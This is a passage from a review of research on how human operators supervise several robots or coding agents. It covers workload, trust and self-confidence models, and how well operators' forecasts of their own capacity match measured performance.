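Participants reported less awareness and more workload with the drone than with the car. The vest raised the awareness score whether or not the cameras were on. Understanding, taken separately, was highest with the vest and cameras together, but it was not significantly better with the vest alone than with the cameras alone. Workload did not differ significantly between the three displays. However, the researchers calculated that the study had less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting a workload effect of the size observed, so the vest might still add a little work.

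In all six combinations, workload ratings correlated with ratings of how much attention the situation demanded (0.55 to 0.90). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable link between workload and awareness, but the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing on this point. The awareness score also subtracts demand, so anyone who finds a task demanding loses points even if they know exactly where every hazard is.

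Participants also reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, but the analysis covers only their ratings. The vest may therefore have made people feel more aware without making them more accurate. The location of the danger was always available in the simulation, whereas a vest linked to a real robot could signal only the hazards that the robot's sensors had detected. An operator who felt well informed by the vest might then look less carefully for hazards the sensors had missed.

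### Too little work

As robots get better, operators may have too little to do. In the Yerkes–Dodson curve, a common model of this effect, performance is best at a moderate workload and falls when there is too much or too little. The original 1908 work was about arousal, and other researchers later applied it to workload. Hart (2010) set out to test the low-workload end of the curve in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

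Hart had people supervise four simulated military vehicles for four hours, while software planned most of the work. Participants searched for hidden targets, kept track of them and approved attacks on hostile ones. There were only four targets, and one became available each hour. The vehicles moved so slowly that crossing the map took almost an hour. Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission, and could use the internet, read, eat and talk. They received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. Thirty participants produced complete data.

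The mission required an average of 1.9 per cent of a participant's time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Participants spent 11.4 per cent, about 27 minutes, because they created extra search tasks and revised plans that needed no revision. Hart had prompted them to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes to create three levels of workload, but all three groups were about equally busy. Boredom may thus lead operators to intervene unnecessarily, as they did with two robots in the maze and three driverless cars.

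Hart used video to classify what people were doing. On average, they gave the mission their full attention for 34 per cent of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22 per cent, and looked away from it for 44 per cent. They spent the largest part of their distracted time on phones, email, homework and reading. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. Two earlier studies that Hart cites found that people monitoring simulated air traffic became slower to spot conflicts and missed more of them over two hours.

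The eight best performers gave the mission their full attention for an average of 42 per cent of the time, slightly more than participants overall. The winner was fully attentive for 75 per cent of the time. The runner-up managed 45 per cent and spent about two hours in a political debate with another participant, but turned back to the mission around 42 times an hour. Three of the eight were less attentive than the overall average, at 31, 21 and 17 per cent. Hart concludes that people did well either through unusual discipline or by switching back to the mission often enough.

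Forty-two checks an hour averages one every 86 seconds. That was enough in a simulation where little happened for long periods, but a robot could enter a road and be hit in much less time. The runner-up's method suits robots that can wait a minute or two, or that reliably call for help.

Hart also compared the results with an earlier experiment on the same system, in which people worked at 30 to 70 per cent utilisation. The quiet mission produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of participants destroyed every hostile target, while five destroyed none. Hart takes this as evidence against the low end of the Yerkes–Dodson curve, but the comparison is rough because the missions differed in length and number of targets. The wide spread is also worrying, because a manager who looked only at the average would miss the operators who had practically stopped doing the job.

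Low utilisation did not guarantee quick responses either. Participants whose missions required more work took longer to answer messages (a correlation of 0.50). Yet nobody was busy for more than about 18 per cent of the time, so by the 70 per cent rule they all had plenty of spare capacity.

### When strain and performance part

People can often keep their results steady by working harder. When a fifth robot joins the team, an operator might scan the feeds faster, stop chatting to colleagues and still rescue every robot in time. The log of rescues would look the same, but the effort rating would rise. The operator may be coping for now but unable to work that hard for a whole shift.

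Missing problems without feeling overloaded is more dangerous. An operator who never sees a cyclist swerve around a robot has no reason to feel strained by it, and a shift can even feel easier when the operator doesn't have to solve the problems they miss. The NASA questionnaire can add to the error because wrongly believing you did well lowers your workload score. People who are about equally busy can also feel different levels of workload. In Hart's study, only the first-placed and third-placed participants reported feeling busy, at 15 and 16 per cent utilisation, while the eighth-placed participant, at 17 per cent, did not.

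Suppose two operators each go from four robots to five, and a supervisor stages 20 events for them to catch each time. The first operator rates the workload 8 out of 20 with four robots and 14 with five, and catches 18 events both times. The second rates it 8 both times, but catches 18 events with four robots and only 13 with five. If the supervisor asks whether they could take one more robot, the first will probably say no and the second yes. A supervisor who relied on these answers would give the sixth robot to the second operator, who is already missing 7 of the 20 events.

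Relying on the event counts alone could also be a mistake. Because the first operator's results have not changed, the supervisor might overrule the refusal and add a sixth robot. But the higher rating may mean the operator has already used up the spare effort that kept the results steady, so a sixth robot could make them drop suddenly.

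## Asking operators how much they can handle

When a manager asks "Could you take one more robot?", the operator has to guess whether that means for ten minutes or a whole shift, on quiet pavements or at busy crossings, and catching every problem or only most of them. Two operators who would perform equally well might therefore give different answers. Several kinds of question are treated as measures of self-confidence, but a manager can check the answers to only some of them.

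### Five kinds of question

The table gives sample wording for an operator who watches two feeds and reports any robot that needs help.

| Kind of question | Sample wording | Scoring against performance |
|---|---|---|
| General rating | "How confident are you in your ability to supervise robots, from 0 to 100?" | Can rank operators, but cannot show overconfidence |
| Forecast for a stated task | "You will watch these two feeds for 30 minutes. Out of every ten problems, how many will you report within ten seconds?" | Compare directly with the share reported in time |
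| Largest comfortable number | "How many robots like these could you comfortably supervise at once?" | Needs a performance standard and tests with different numbers of robots |
| Confidence in one decision | "You left the right-hand robot to cross alone. How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that it needs no help?" | Compare with outcomes over many decisions |
| Rating after the fact | "Out of every ten problems in the last 30 minutes, how many did you report within ten seconds?" | Compare directly, but it measures hindsight |

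A general rating isn't measured in the same units as performance. If an operator gives a rating of 70 and then catches 14 of 20 problems, the match is meaningless because the rating was never defined as a percentage of problems caught. A manager can still check whether operators with higher ratings catch more problems (discrimination), but cannot calculate a bias. A general rating may also reflect a person's usual outlook more than the task. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, distinguish self-confidence, which changes from moment to moment, from self-efficacy, which they treat as a lasting personality trait.

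The largest number of robots an operator feels able to supervise comfortably is hard to check for accuracy, though it looks like the most useful answer for setting the ratio of robots to operators. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of people supervising several software coding agents, asked participants how many agents they felt able to supervise comfortably at once. The question didn't specify for how long or to what standard, and the word "comfortably" encourages people to consider strain rather than missed problems. To check an answer, a manager would have to define acceptable performance, then test the operator with the stated number and with one more. An operator who said four but still meets the standard with five has underestimated.

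Small changes in wording can change the answer a lot, such as when a manager asks for the most someone has ever handled instead of what they usually handle. In interviews for the same project, 8 of 14 experienced developers said they usually ran three coding sessions at once, but the most they had ever run ranged from three to eight.

An operator's confidence ratings for individual decisions are useful only when there are many of them. If an operator is 80 per cent confident in each of 50 decisions to leave a robot alone, the robot should need no help in about 40 of those cases. Asking for a rating at every decision would interrupt the work, so a trainer might pause a simulation at chosen moments to ask. If operators give ratings afterwards, they have to do so before seeing the results, and they cannot account for problems they never noticed.

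### Trust and the choice of manual control

An operator may say "I can handle five" out of self-confidence or out of trust in the robots. Researchers first separated the two in experiments with a single industrial process, where people could choose between automatic and manual control.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could replace the plant's three automatic controllers with manual control, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Gao and Lee describe a later version of the plant, in which operators adjusted two pumps and a heater to produce as much orange juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it.

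Lee and Moray published an influential account of this work in 1994. According to Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Lee and Moray found that the use of automatic control correlated strongly with the difference between trust and self-confidence. Their equation has this form:

automatic use now = *a* × previous automatic use + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + *c* × individual bias + random variation

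The researchers estimated the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from the data. An operator with a trust rating of 80 and a self-confidence rating of 60 will tend to leave the plant on automatic. If practice raises their self-confidence to 90, they will tend to take over, even though the controllers have not changed.

The equation accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much Lee's operators used the three controllers. Some of this comes from previous use, which the equation includes along with trust and self-confidence, because anyone who stays on one setting for several trials is easy to predict. But the result held when Lee repeated the experiment with different faults. Operators' individual biases also matched their general attitudes to automation.

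People do not switch between automatic and manual control every time the difference between their trust and self-confidence changes sign. In the experiment that Gao and Lee analysed, 24 people ran the plant in four-minute trials, with faults in either the automatic or the manual controls. Most spent a whole trial on one setting. Gao and Lee therefore added a threshold to their model, so that people switch only when the difference is large enough. Suppose the threshold is 20 points and an operator on automatic has a trust rating of 70. If their self-confidence rises from 60 to 85, they stay on automatic, but if it then rises to 95, they switch to manual. A manager who watched only the operator's behaviour would miss the first rise.

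People's beliefs about automation may affect whether they use it more than its actual quality does. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research on automation that people switch on themselves. In that research, people's decision to use it depended on their trust combined with their self-confidence, not on the automation's accuracy or the difficulty of the task. However, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, say it is unclear how closely the trust people report matches their use of automation.

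### The Purdue model

Williams and colleagues at Purdue University doubted that a simple difference could explain these choices. They had 340 people play an online game, steering a penguin past six obstacles as fast as possible. They excluded another 27 who finished the study but seemed to be rushing through without trying. Before each of ten trials, players chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", and after each trial they rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100.

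The assistant only multiplied the player's mouse movements by a fixed factor between 0.7 and 1.5, which changed after the fifth trial. Damping the movements might help a player who overreacts and hinder one who is already steering well. The researchers wanted both effects because they needed examples of trust and self-confidence rising and falling.

Their model places each player in one of four hidden states, which combine high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. The chance of moving to another state depends on whether the player's collisions and time have improved and on how strongly the assistant scales the mouse. The table shows the estimated chance that a player in each state turns the assistant on.

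| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

Under the difference rule, players with high trust and low self-confidence should have been the most likely to use the assistant, but in the model they were as likely to leave it off as to turn it on. Players with high trust and high self-confidence should have had no clear preference, yet they nearly always turned it on, so being sure of one's own ability does not necessarily make a person refuse help.

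The model also predicted players' choices better than the difference rule did, scoring 0.72 against 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of that advantage may be because the researchers had fitted the model to the same players' choices, while the difference rule used the players' ratings unadjusted.

The results for players with low self-confidence are less reliable. After fitting the model, the researchers labelled its hidden states as high or low trust based on how often players in each state used the assistant. For players with low self-confidence, those rates were 51 and 50 per cent, too close to tell the states apart. In the model, these players also nearly always moved from low to high trust after doing worse. Williams and colleagues suggest that the players blamed themselves rather than the assistant, but mislabelled states could produce the same pattern.

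The model would be difficult to apply to several robots. Players had one penguin and made their choice between trials, so they never had to leave one robot to help another. Their self-confidence was about steering, which is a different skill from dividing attention. The number of states would double with each added robot if the operator could trust some robots and not others. Two robots would need eight states and seven would need 256, even with only one kind of self-confidence. The version for one penguin already has 152 numbers to estimate, and Williams and colleagues warn that modest additions greatly increase the data required.

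### What confident operators do differently

When an operator supervises several robots, the difference between their trust in a robot and their confidence in themselves could affect which robots they take over and which they leave alone. No experiment described here tests this directly, so what follows extrapolates from results with one process or one penguin.

Suppose an operator's trust is 40 for a robot stalled at a kerb ramp and 80 for one approaching a crossing, and their confidence in their own steering is 70. Under the difference rule, they would take over the first robot, because their confidence exceeds their trust in it, and leave the second alone. If their confidence rose to 95, they would take over both under the rule, which is impossible. The rule also doesn't account for the fact that steering one robot leaves the other unsupervised. An operator may therefore be wrong to take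 over the stalled robot even when they correctly judge that they can free it faster than its software would.

An operator who feels sure of catching any problem in time may leave a robot unwatched for longer, while one who feels sure of their steering may step in too soon. A single question about confidence would give both the same score, so it makes sense to ask separately about noticing problems, solving them and keeping track of the other robots.

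Operators probably neglect the feeds of robots they trust more. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. When time is fixed, extra checks on a distrusted robot leave less time for the others. Trust also factors into fan-out, since an operator who overestimates how long a robot can run alone will come back to it too late.

Self-confidence also affects whether an operator asks for help. An operator who is unsure whether a parked van blocks the route might ask a colleague, which keeps the robot waiting but avoids a wrong answer. A company could have operators rate their confidence in each answer as a percentage and send anything below, say, 80 per cent to a second person. That would catch mistakes only if operators were less confident when they were wrong. Judging whether to accept another robot is harder than judging a single answer, because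 the operator has to predict how a whole shift will go.

### Where the answers come from

Recent results clearly affect people's self-confidence when they can see them. In Williams and colleagues' game, players who hit one obstacle rated their self-confidence about 7.5 points lower than players who hit none, and those who hit four rated it about 23.5 points lower. These figures are adjusted for trust, game time, trial number and use of the assistant. Together, collisions and these other factors explained only about 21 per cent of the variation in self-confidence. Players also saw every collision, whereas an operator who misses a cyclist on another feed won't find out unless someone reports it.

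Each extra 10 points of trust in the robot also went with about 2.4 extra points of self-confidence. One may influence the other, or some people may give high ratings to everything. Self-confidence was about 5 points lower when the assistant was on. Players may have credited the assistant with part of a good result, but less confident players may also have been more likely to turn it on.

Operators' self-confidence is slow to reflect a change in their performance. In Gao and Lee's model, apart from random variation, each new level of self-confidence is the average of the previous level and the person's latest estimate of their own ability. Suppose an operator starts at 80, and a run of difficult shifts would justify only 40. Their self-confidence falls to 60 after the first shift, 50 after the second and 45 after the third, so a manager who asks after one bad shift would still get too high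 an answer. Similarly, in the Purdue model, players with high self-confidence had at least an 81 per cent chance of keeping it after a trial in which both their collisions and their time got worse.

People learn from practice only about the work they have practised. Gao and Lee point out that operators could see how well they controlled the plant by hand only while they were controlling it by hand. Operators whose robots rarely need steering therefore have little recent evidence of their own steering skill. In an hour with one robot, a new operator can learn how to read its feed and free it from a kerb, but not what they would miss with a second robot running. They can only guess how well they would handle two, based on the part of the job that stays the same.

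Operators may also judge how many robots they can handle by how easy the work feels. A display that collects every robot's status in one place can make the team of robots feel smaller, whether or not it helps the operator spot mistakes.

### When a better interface raises the number

Long and colleagues tested such a display with coding agents, which write and test code by themselves but sometimes need a person to answer a question or correct them. The 16 developers each worked on two small projects, with up to 20 minutes and six tasks per project. They used an ordinary coding assistant for one project and added ParallelPilot for the other. ParallelPilot planned the order of tasks, recorded each agent's work and showed on a dashboard which agents needed attention. Half the rows in the table are ratings from 1 to 7.

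| Average per person | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents run at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they felt they could comfortably supervise | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Confidence in stopping, correcting or steering an agent | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

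The better interface increased the work completed and raised the number of agents people expected to supervise comfortably by 1.44. The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Participants felt much better informed about when to step in, but hardly more able to do it well.

If operators' output and the number of robots they say they can handle both rise, that does not show that their estimates are accurate. Suppose a new display raises the number of robots an operator can supervise from three to four, and the number they say they can supervise from four to six. The operator now overestimates by two robots instead of one.

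The experiment could not rule this out, because nobody had to supervise the number they named. With ParallelPilot, participants named an average of 0.75 more agents than the most they had run at once, compared with 0.25 more with ordinary tools. So the tool raised their estimates by more than it raised the number they ran. The number they ran did not measure capacity either, because in each project two tasks changed the same file and one task depended on another, so a developer who avoided conflicts could run only four of the six at once. Fifteen of the 16 participants also described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running several agents, so they had little practice to base a forecast on.

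The measure of output left out much of what supervision is for. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes participants reported, but they did not require participants to review it or measure how many of the agents' mistakes participants caught. One participant said that with the tool there was "a tendency to just keep going forward" and less inclination to inspect the work closely.

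The feeling of efficiency and the extra output may have had different causes. People whose ratings for planning and dividing the work improved most tended to have the largest gains in tasks completed (a correlation of 0.55). Those whose ratings for monitoring improved most tended to feel more efficient (0.62), but Long and colleagues found no significant link between better monitoring ratings and extra output. With 16 people, these correlations are only suggestive, but they fit the possibility that people named a higher number because keeping track felt easier, while better planning increased their output.

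Supervising too many coding agents is also less risky than supervising too many robots. A stalled agent usually only delays the work, so it can wait. An operator cannot safely leave a robot waiting in the middle of a road.

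## Checking self-judgements against performance

The developers who expected to supervise four coding agents comfortably never had to do it. An operator's forecast about robots is just as unproven until someone compares it with the operator's measured performance. The comparison shows bias, which is how far forecasts fall above or below performance on average, and discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate stronger operators from weaker ones. Managers need good discrimination to choose operators and low bias to set the number of robots per operator.

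### Forecasts that are too high and forecasts in the wrong order

Suppose four operators each supervise three robots and report 80, 75, 70 and 65 per cent of problems in time. The table shows two sets of forecasts they might have made beforehand.

| Operator | Score | High forecasts | Scrambled forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | 65 |
| B | 75 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| D | 65 | 80 | 75 |
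| Average | 72.5 | 87.5 | 72.5 |

The high forecasts are all 15 points above the scores, so their bias is plus 15, but they rank the operators correctly (a correlation of 1). The scrambled forecasts have no bias, because the errors of −15, +5, 0 and +10 cancel. Their correlation with the scores comes from multiplying each operator's distance from the average score by the same operator's distance from the average forecast. The four products add up to −50. A perfect match would give 125, so the correlation is −50 ÷ 125, or −0.4, which means that operators with higher forecasts tended to have lower scores.

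A manager using the high forecasts to pick the two best operators for a busy district would choose well, picking A and B. With the scrambled forecasts, the manager would pick B and D, who average 70 per cent, slightly worse than two operators picked at random.

The scrambled forecasts are the better guide for setting a ratio. If the company requires the crew to catch 75 per cent of problems, a manager using them would correctly conclude that three robots each is slightly too many. A manager using the high forecasts would conclude that the crew could easily meet that requirement. A manager who knew the bias could subtract 15 points from each high forecast, but only for teams of three robots, because the same crew's forecasts might be 5 points too high with two robots and 30 too high with five.

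Scores are uncertain too. An operator who catches 75 per cent of problems in the long run will score below 65 or above 85 on about one in five 20-problem tests. With scores this noisy, even operators with perfect self-knowledge would seem to rank themselves badly. Reliably distinguishing two operators who are five points apart takes roughly 600 problems per person. Discrimination is even harder to measure in a small crew. With eight operators, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Bias is easier to estimate because it needs only the crew's average.

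### Confidence with one robot

Beginners may not know enough to see what they are doing badly. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang and colleagues compared the confidence of people with different amounts of experience. Their 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each person supervised one simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems, so the study did not test how people divide attention between robots.

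The researchers recorded the robot's movements in advance, including a point in each tunnel system where it got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could intervene once per tunnel system by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to, which immediately ended the run. The researchers later continued the simulation from that waypoint and measured how much ground the robot covered.

The study compared 11 novices, 11 intermediates who knew some robotics but not this simulator, and five experienced participants. The novices intervened earliest, and the robot covered less ground after their interventions than after those of the other two groups. It did not do significantly better with a novice's help than alone. In one tunnel system, the robot did better alone than with human help.

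On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, intermediates at 4.17 and experienced participants at 6.8. A manager who picked operators by confidence would treat novices and experienced participants alike and pass over the intermediates, even though the intermediates intervened better than the novices. Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices may overestimate their abilities while intermediates are more aware of their limits. General ratings like these cannot establish whether a group was overconfident or underconfident, but they do show that confidence was a poor guide to which groups performed better.

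The novices also had little chance to find out that they were wrong, because each run stopped at the intervention and nobody saw whether the waypoint had freed the robot or sent it into a wall. Intermediates may have known enough about robots to imagine how a waypoint could fail.

The exact size of the difference in confidence is doubtful. Only 19 people gave a rating: seven novices, seven intermediates and all five experienced participants. The paper reports an F of 23.29, where F is the variation between the groups' averages divided by the variation within groups, but the printed averages and standard deviations give about 9 (16.7 ÷ 1.86). An F of 9 would still be unlikely to arise by chance (probability about 0.002), and it fits the paper's comparisons between pairs of groups better than 23.29 does. One rating may also be missing, because 4.17 is a possible average of six whole-number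 ratings but not of seven.

The analysis of the performance results treats the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four. This makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Most participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to step in. This preference appeared especially strong among novices, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Evidently, a person can be confident about fixing a problem and still want help noticing it.

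News coverage of accidents often mentions overconfidence. *Modeling operator self-assessment in human-autonomy teaming settings* (Cummings, Li and Zhu, 2022) cites reports that attribute a deadly plane crash in Pakistan and a Reaper drone crash in Afghanistan to overconfident pilots. Such reports show that overconfidence can be dangerous, but not how common it is, because investigators have no reason to examine the confidence of pilots who land safely.

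### Knowing which decisions are doubtful

Discrimination can also apply to one person's decisions, and a rule that sends doubtful answers to a colleague depends on it. Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* with 100 people recruited online and included 80 in the analysis.

In each of 100 trials, participants steered two identical-looking simulated robots, one after the other, towards a narrow gap for six seconds each. One robot responded to the keyboard after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. Participants then chose the robot with the shorter delay and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The difference in delay became smaller after two correct choices in a row and larger after one mistake, so nobody could get nearly everything right.

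The researchers paired each of a person's right choices with each of their wrong ones. The person's score was the share of pairs in which the right choice had the higher confidence rating, with ties counting as half. Suppose someone gives confidence ratings of 4, 3 and 2 to three right choices, and 3 and 1 to two wrong ones. Of the six pairs, the right choice has the higher rating in four and ties in one, so the score is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. A person whose confidence is unrelated to being right scores 0.5 on average, and one whose right choices always have higher ratings than their wrong ones scores 1.

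The average score was about 0.6, so participants' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues call this score confidence calibration, but it does not measure bias. If someone whose ratings were all 1, 2 or 3 had rated every choice one point higher, their score would be the same.

The researchers then matched participants in all 3,160 possible pairs, though the partners never met, and compared trials in which both had faced the same two delays. When partners had chosen different robots, the researchers took the more confident partner's choice, which was right more often than the better performer's.

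Following the more confident partner worked only if at least one partner's confidence was informative. It did worse than always following the better performer when both partners scored below 0.55, and better when one or both scored above 0.65. It also reduced accuracy when the partners' success rates differed by more than eight points, because a weaker partner who felt sure could overrule a stronger one.

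The benefit also applies only to disagreements, which made up 1,932 of the 4,148 joint decisions. If the method were right 10 percentage points more often in those cases, the pair would be right only about five points more often overall. Each participant appears in 79 pairs, but the significance tests treat the pairs as independent, so the benefit is less certain than the test results suggest.

A company would probably see confidence scores lower than 0.6. The researchers excluded people who were right less than 65 per cent of the time or gave the same confidence rating in more than 95 trials, but a working crew may include such people. If an operator is always "very sure", a supervisor can't use those ratings to decide which answers to check.

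This experiment had two robots, but participants never left one running while they dealt with the other. They judged how quickly each robot responded, so their judgements give little evidence of whether operators know what they miss on a second feed.

### Confidence while watching 30 ships

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) used a task more like watching a fleet, although it involved no robots. Thirty-five people, most of them students, each watched 30 simulated vessels on a map in 12-minute sessions. They classified each vessel as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting how many of its seven features looked suspicious. Some features changed a third and two thirds of the way through, so participants had to keep checking vessels they had already classified.

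After each session, participants rated their confidence in their classifications from 0 to 100. The average rating was 74, and they classified 81 per cent of the vessels correctly. This general rating cannot show a bias either, although the gap looks like mild underconfidence.

Participants also answered true-or-false questions about what had happened in the session and rated their confidence in each answer. They got between 57 and 67 per cent right, depending on the session, when guessing would get 50, and they were overconfident by 8 to 14 points. They had seemed cautious about their classifications, so asking about only one of the two would have given an incomplete picture of how well they judged themselves.

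The most serious mistakes are also hard to see in the figure of 81 per cent. Participants recognised 96 to 98 per cent of friendly vessels but only 60 to 75 per cent of suspect ones. Similarly, a robot operator could be right to feel confident about most of the fleet and still miss a third of the robots in trouble. A forecast is therefore more useful if it covers only the robots that need help.

Accuracy ranged from 77 to 85 per cent across sessions, but confidence did not differ significantly between them. Schulze and colleagues excluded four people with unusually low results. If poor performers overestimate themselves most, the full group may have been more overconfident than the people included in the published figures.

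### Forecasting the cost of a second task

Before adding a robot, a manager wants to know how much worse the operator will do. Finley, Benjamin and McCarley (2014), in *Metacognition of multitasking*, asked participants for a similar forecast in two laboratory experiments without robots. Participants used a mouse to keep a cursor inside a small target that moved erratically around a circular track. They separately practised a memory task, comparing each item they heard with the item one, two or three steps earlier. The researchers told them how well they had tracked the target when that was their only task. Participants then forecast how much of the time they would stay on target while doing both tasks, then did both.

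The table shows the averages for the 69 people in the first experiment.

| Memory task | Forecast time on target | Actual time on target | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step back | 50% | 58% | −8 |
| Two steps back | 42% | 56% | −14 |
| Three steps back | 34% | 55% | −21 |

The 48 people in the second experiment produced almost the same figures. In the last practice session without the memory task, participants in the first experiment had stayed on target 61 per cent of the time. Adding the memory task therefore reduced their tracking score by about 3 to 6 points, but they had predicted a drop of 11 to 27. They correctly predicted that a harder memory task would lower their score more, but they greatly overestimated the drop.

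The forecasts also did not predict whose performance would drop most. Across participants, the correlation between the forecast drop and the actual drop was close to zero. A supervisor who excused the people with the largest forecast drops from the double task would have done about as well by choosing people at random.

Part of the reason may be that there was little to predict, since chance variation can easily outweigh the real differences between people when everyone's score falls by a few points. But participants' forecasts varied much more than their results. In the first experiment, forecasts had a standard deviation of about 20 points and scores had one of 11, so people differed less in ability than they believed.

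Practice may explain some of the excessive caution. Tracking scores had risen from 56 to 63 per cent between the first two practice sessions. If participants were still improving when they combined the tasks, the improvement would have hidden some of the drop in tracking caused by doing both at once. Their memory scores were slightly higher in the combined sessions than in practice, so they did not keep up their tracking by neglecting the memory task.

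This does not show that adding another feed will reduce a robot operator's performance less than they fear. Participants tracked by eye and did the memory task by ear, whereas an operator has to watch both video feeds. The student pilots found far fewer bunkers with two drones than with one, so a forecast of a large drop would have been more accurate than a forecast of a small one.

### Ranking oneself against other people

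People look less cautious when they compare themselves with others. In *Who Multi-Tasks and Why?*, Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues (2013) asked 310 University of Utah students to rank their ability to multitask on a scale from 0 (the bottom) to 100 (the top), with 50 as average. Students ranked themselves once against other students and once against adults in general, and the researchers averaged the two answers.

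The average was 63. Of the 277 students in the analysis, 193 put themselves above average, 30 at average and 54 below. Some of this confidence could be justified, since students may do better than the average adult at demanding mental tasks. But the students' two answers were strongly correlated (0.91), and as a group they cannot be far above the average student.

The researchers then compared the rankings with a test in which students alternated between checking simple sums and memorising letters. After two to five letters, students recalled them in order and scored points only if they got the whole set right. The correlation between this score and the students' rankings was just 0.08.

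Sanbonmatsu and colleagues treat the test as a measure of multitasking because it combines two unrelated tasks. But the sums and letters appear one at a time, so, unlike in robot supervision, nothing happens on one task while the student is busy with the other. The score also counts only the letters, so a student who is excellent at noticing trouble across several screens could still get an average score for memorising letters.

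Similar memory tests do predict some of the difficulty people have with two tasks. In three small experiments, *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* found that a second task delayed people less if they had better memory scores, with correlations of −0.38 to −0.54. The scores accounted for only 14 to 29 per cent of the variation in delay.

If the Utah test had a correlation of 0.5 with true multitasking ability, for example, even students who knew their ability perfectly would produce a correlation of only 0.5 between their rankings and the test. The observed correlation of 0.08 would then imply a correlation of about 0.16 between the students' rankings and their true ability. Allowing for chance in a sample of 277, it could be as high as 0.4. The students probably judged their ability poorly, but perhaps not as poorly as the observed correlation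 implies.

Students who more often used several media at once, or a phone while driving, tended to score lower on the test and to rate their own ability higher. If operators behave similarly, a company that gives extra robots to volunteers could end up choosing people who enjoy doing several things at once, whether or not they are good at it.

### Judging performance while busy

A manager might instead ask operators how they did after the work is done. But watching several robots may leave operators less attention for judging their own performance. Konishi, Berberian and colleagues (2021), in *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm*, tested this in a laboratory without robots.

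Participants followed a moving dot with a mouse, judged whether flashed cartoon figures looked angry or friendly, and pressed a key when a spoken number matched the one two places earlier. They did these tasks one at a time or all together, in stretches of 12 to 21 seconds. After each stretch, they estimated their performance as a percentage, the same unit the researchers used to score it. The analysis covered 17 people.

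To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how much actual performance rose with each extra point of self-rating. If stretches that a person rated 20 points higher were 10 points better, the result would be 0.5. The figure was lower for all three tasks when people did them together, so a good rating was a weaker sign that the stretch had gone well. It fell for 14 of the 17 participants on following the dot and for 12 on each of the other tasks.

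The dot-following task gives the clearest evidence that self-judgement can worsen even when performance does not. Participants kept the mouse on the dot 43 per cent of the time when that was their only task and 45 per cent when they did all three, but they became worse at telling their good stretches from their bad ones. So if an operator's results stayed steady with more robots, a supervisor could not assume that the operator was still judging those results as well.

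Fifteen of the 17 participants also rated themselves too low when they did all three tasks. A fixed correction to their ratings would remove the average error but would not help them tell which periods had gone badly. An operator who feels that a busy hour went poorly may not know which parts of it to check for missed problems.

The loss might not appear with every combination of tasks. In an earlier experiment by Konishi and colleagues, people doing two visual tasks at once judged their decisions as accurately as when they did only one. Participants in that experiment judged single decisions, whereas those in the later one judged their performance over a whole stretch of the task, which is closer to what a manager would ask about at the end of a shift.

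People also underestimate the time they lose by switching tasks. Bratzke and Bryce (2019), in *Introspection is not always blind to the costs of multitasking*, showed 48 people two digits in a row. Each digit's position determined whether they had to judge it as odd or even, or as above or below five. They then estimated how long their second answer had taken. When the second digit followed almost immediately, switching questions added 267 milliseconds to that answer, but people's estimates rose by only 139. With slightly more time to prepare, switching added 185 milliseconds and estimates rose by 93.

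Participants noticed that switching took extra time but reported only about half of it. Nobody has shown that the same proportion applies to getting used to a new street scene, which takes seconds. If it did, an operator who felt that returning to a feed took two seconds would need about four.

The error is worse when two tasks overlap. Bratzke and Bryce describe earlier experiments in which a second signal arrived while people were still responding to the first. People responded late to the second signal, but their estimates of their response times included almost none of the delay. One explanation is that the first task keeps people from noticing the second signal until they have finished. An operator who is freeing a stalled robot might also believe they answered the next alert promptly, because they count from when they noticed it. The software's log can show when the alert arrived.

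### Why the errors go in both directions

The table compares the studies. It leaves out the experiment on switching, which measured only estimates of time.

| Study | Robots at once | Self-judgement | Average error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 1 | Confidence in interventions | Cannot be calculated | Novices rated themselves about as highly as experienced people |
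| Nguyen and colleagues | 1, then another | Confidence in each choice | Cannot be calculated | A little better than chance |
| Schulze and colleagues | None | Confidence in answers about the scene | 8 to 14 points too high | Confidence in the task did not follow changes in accuracy |
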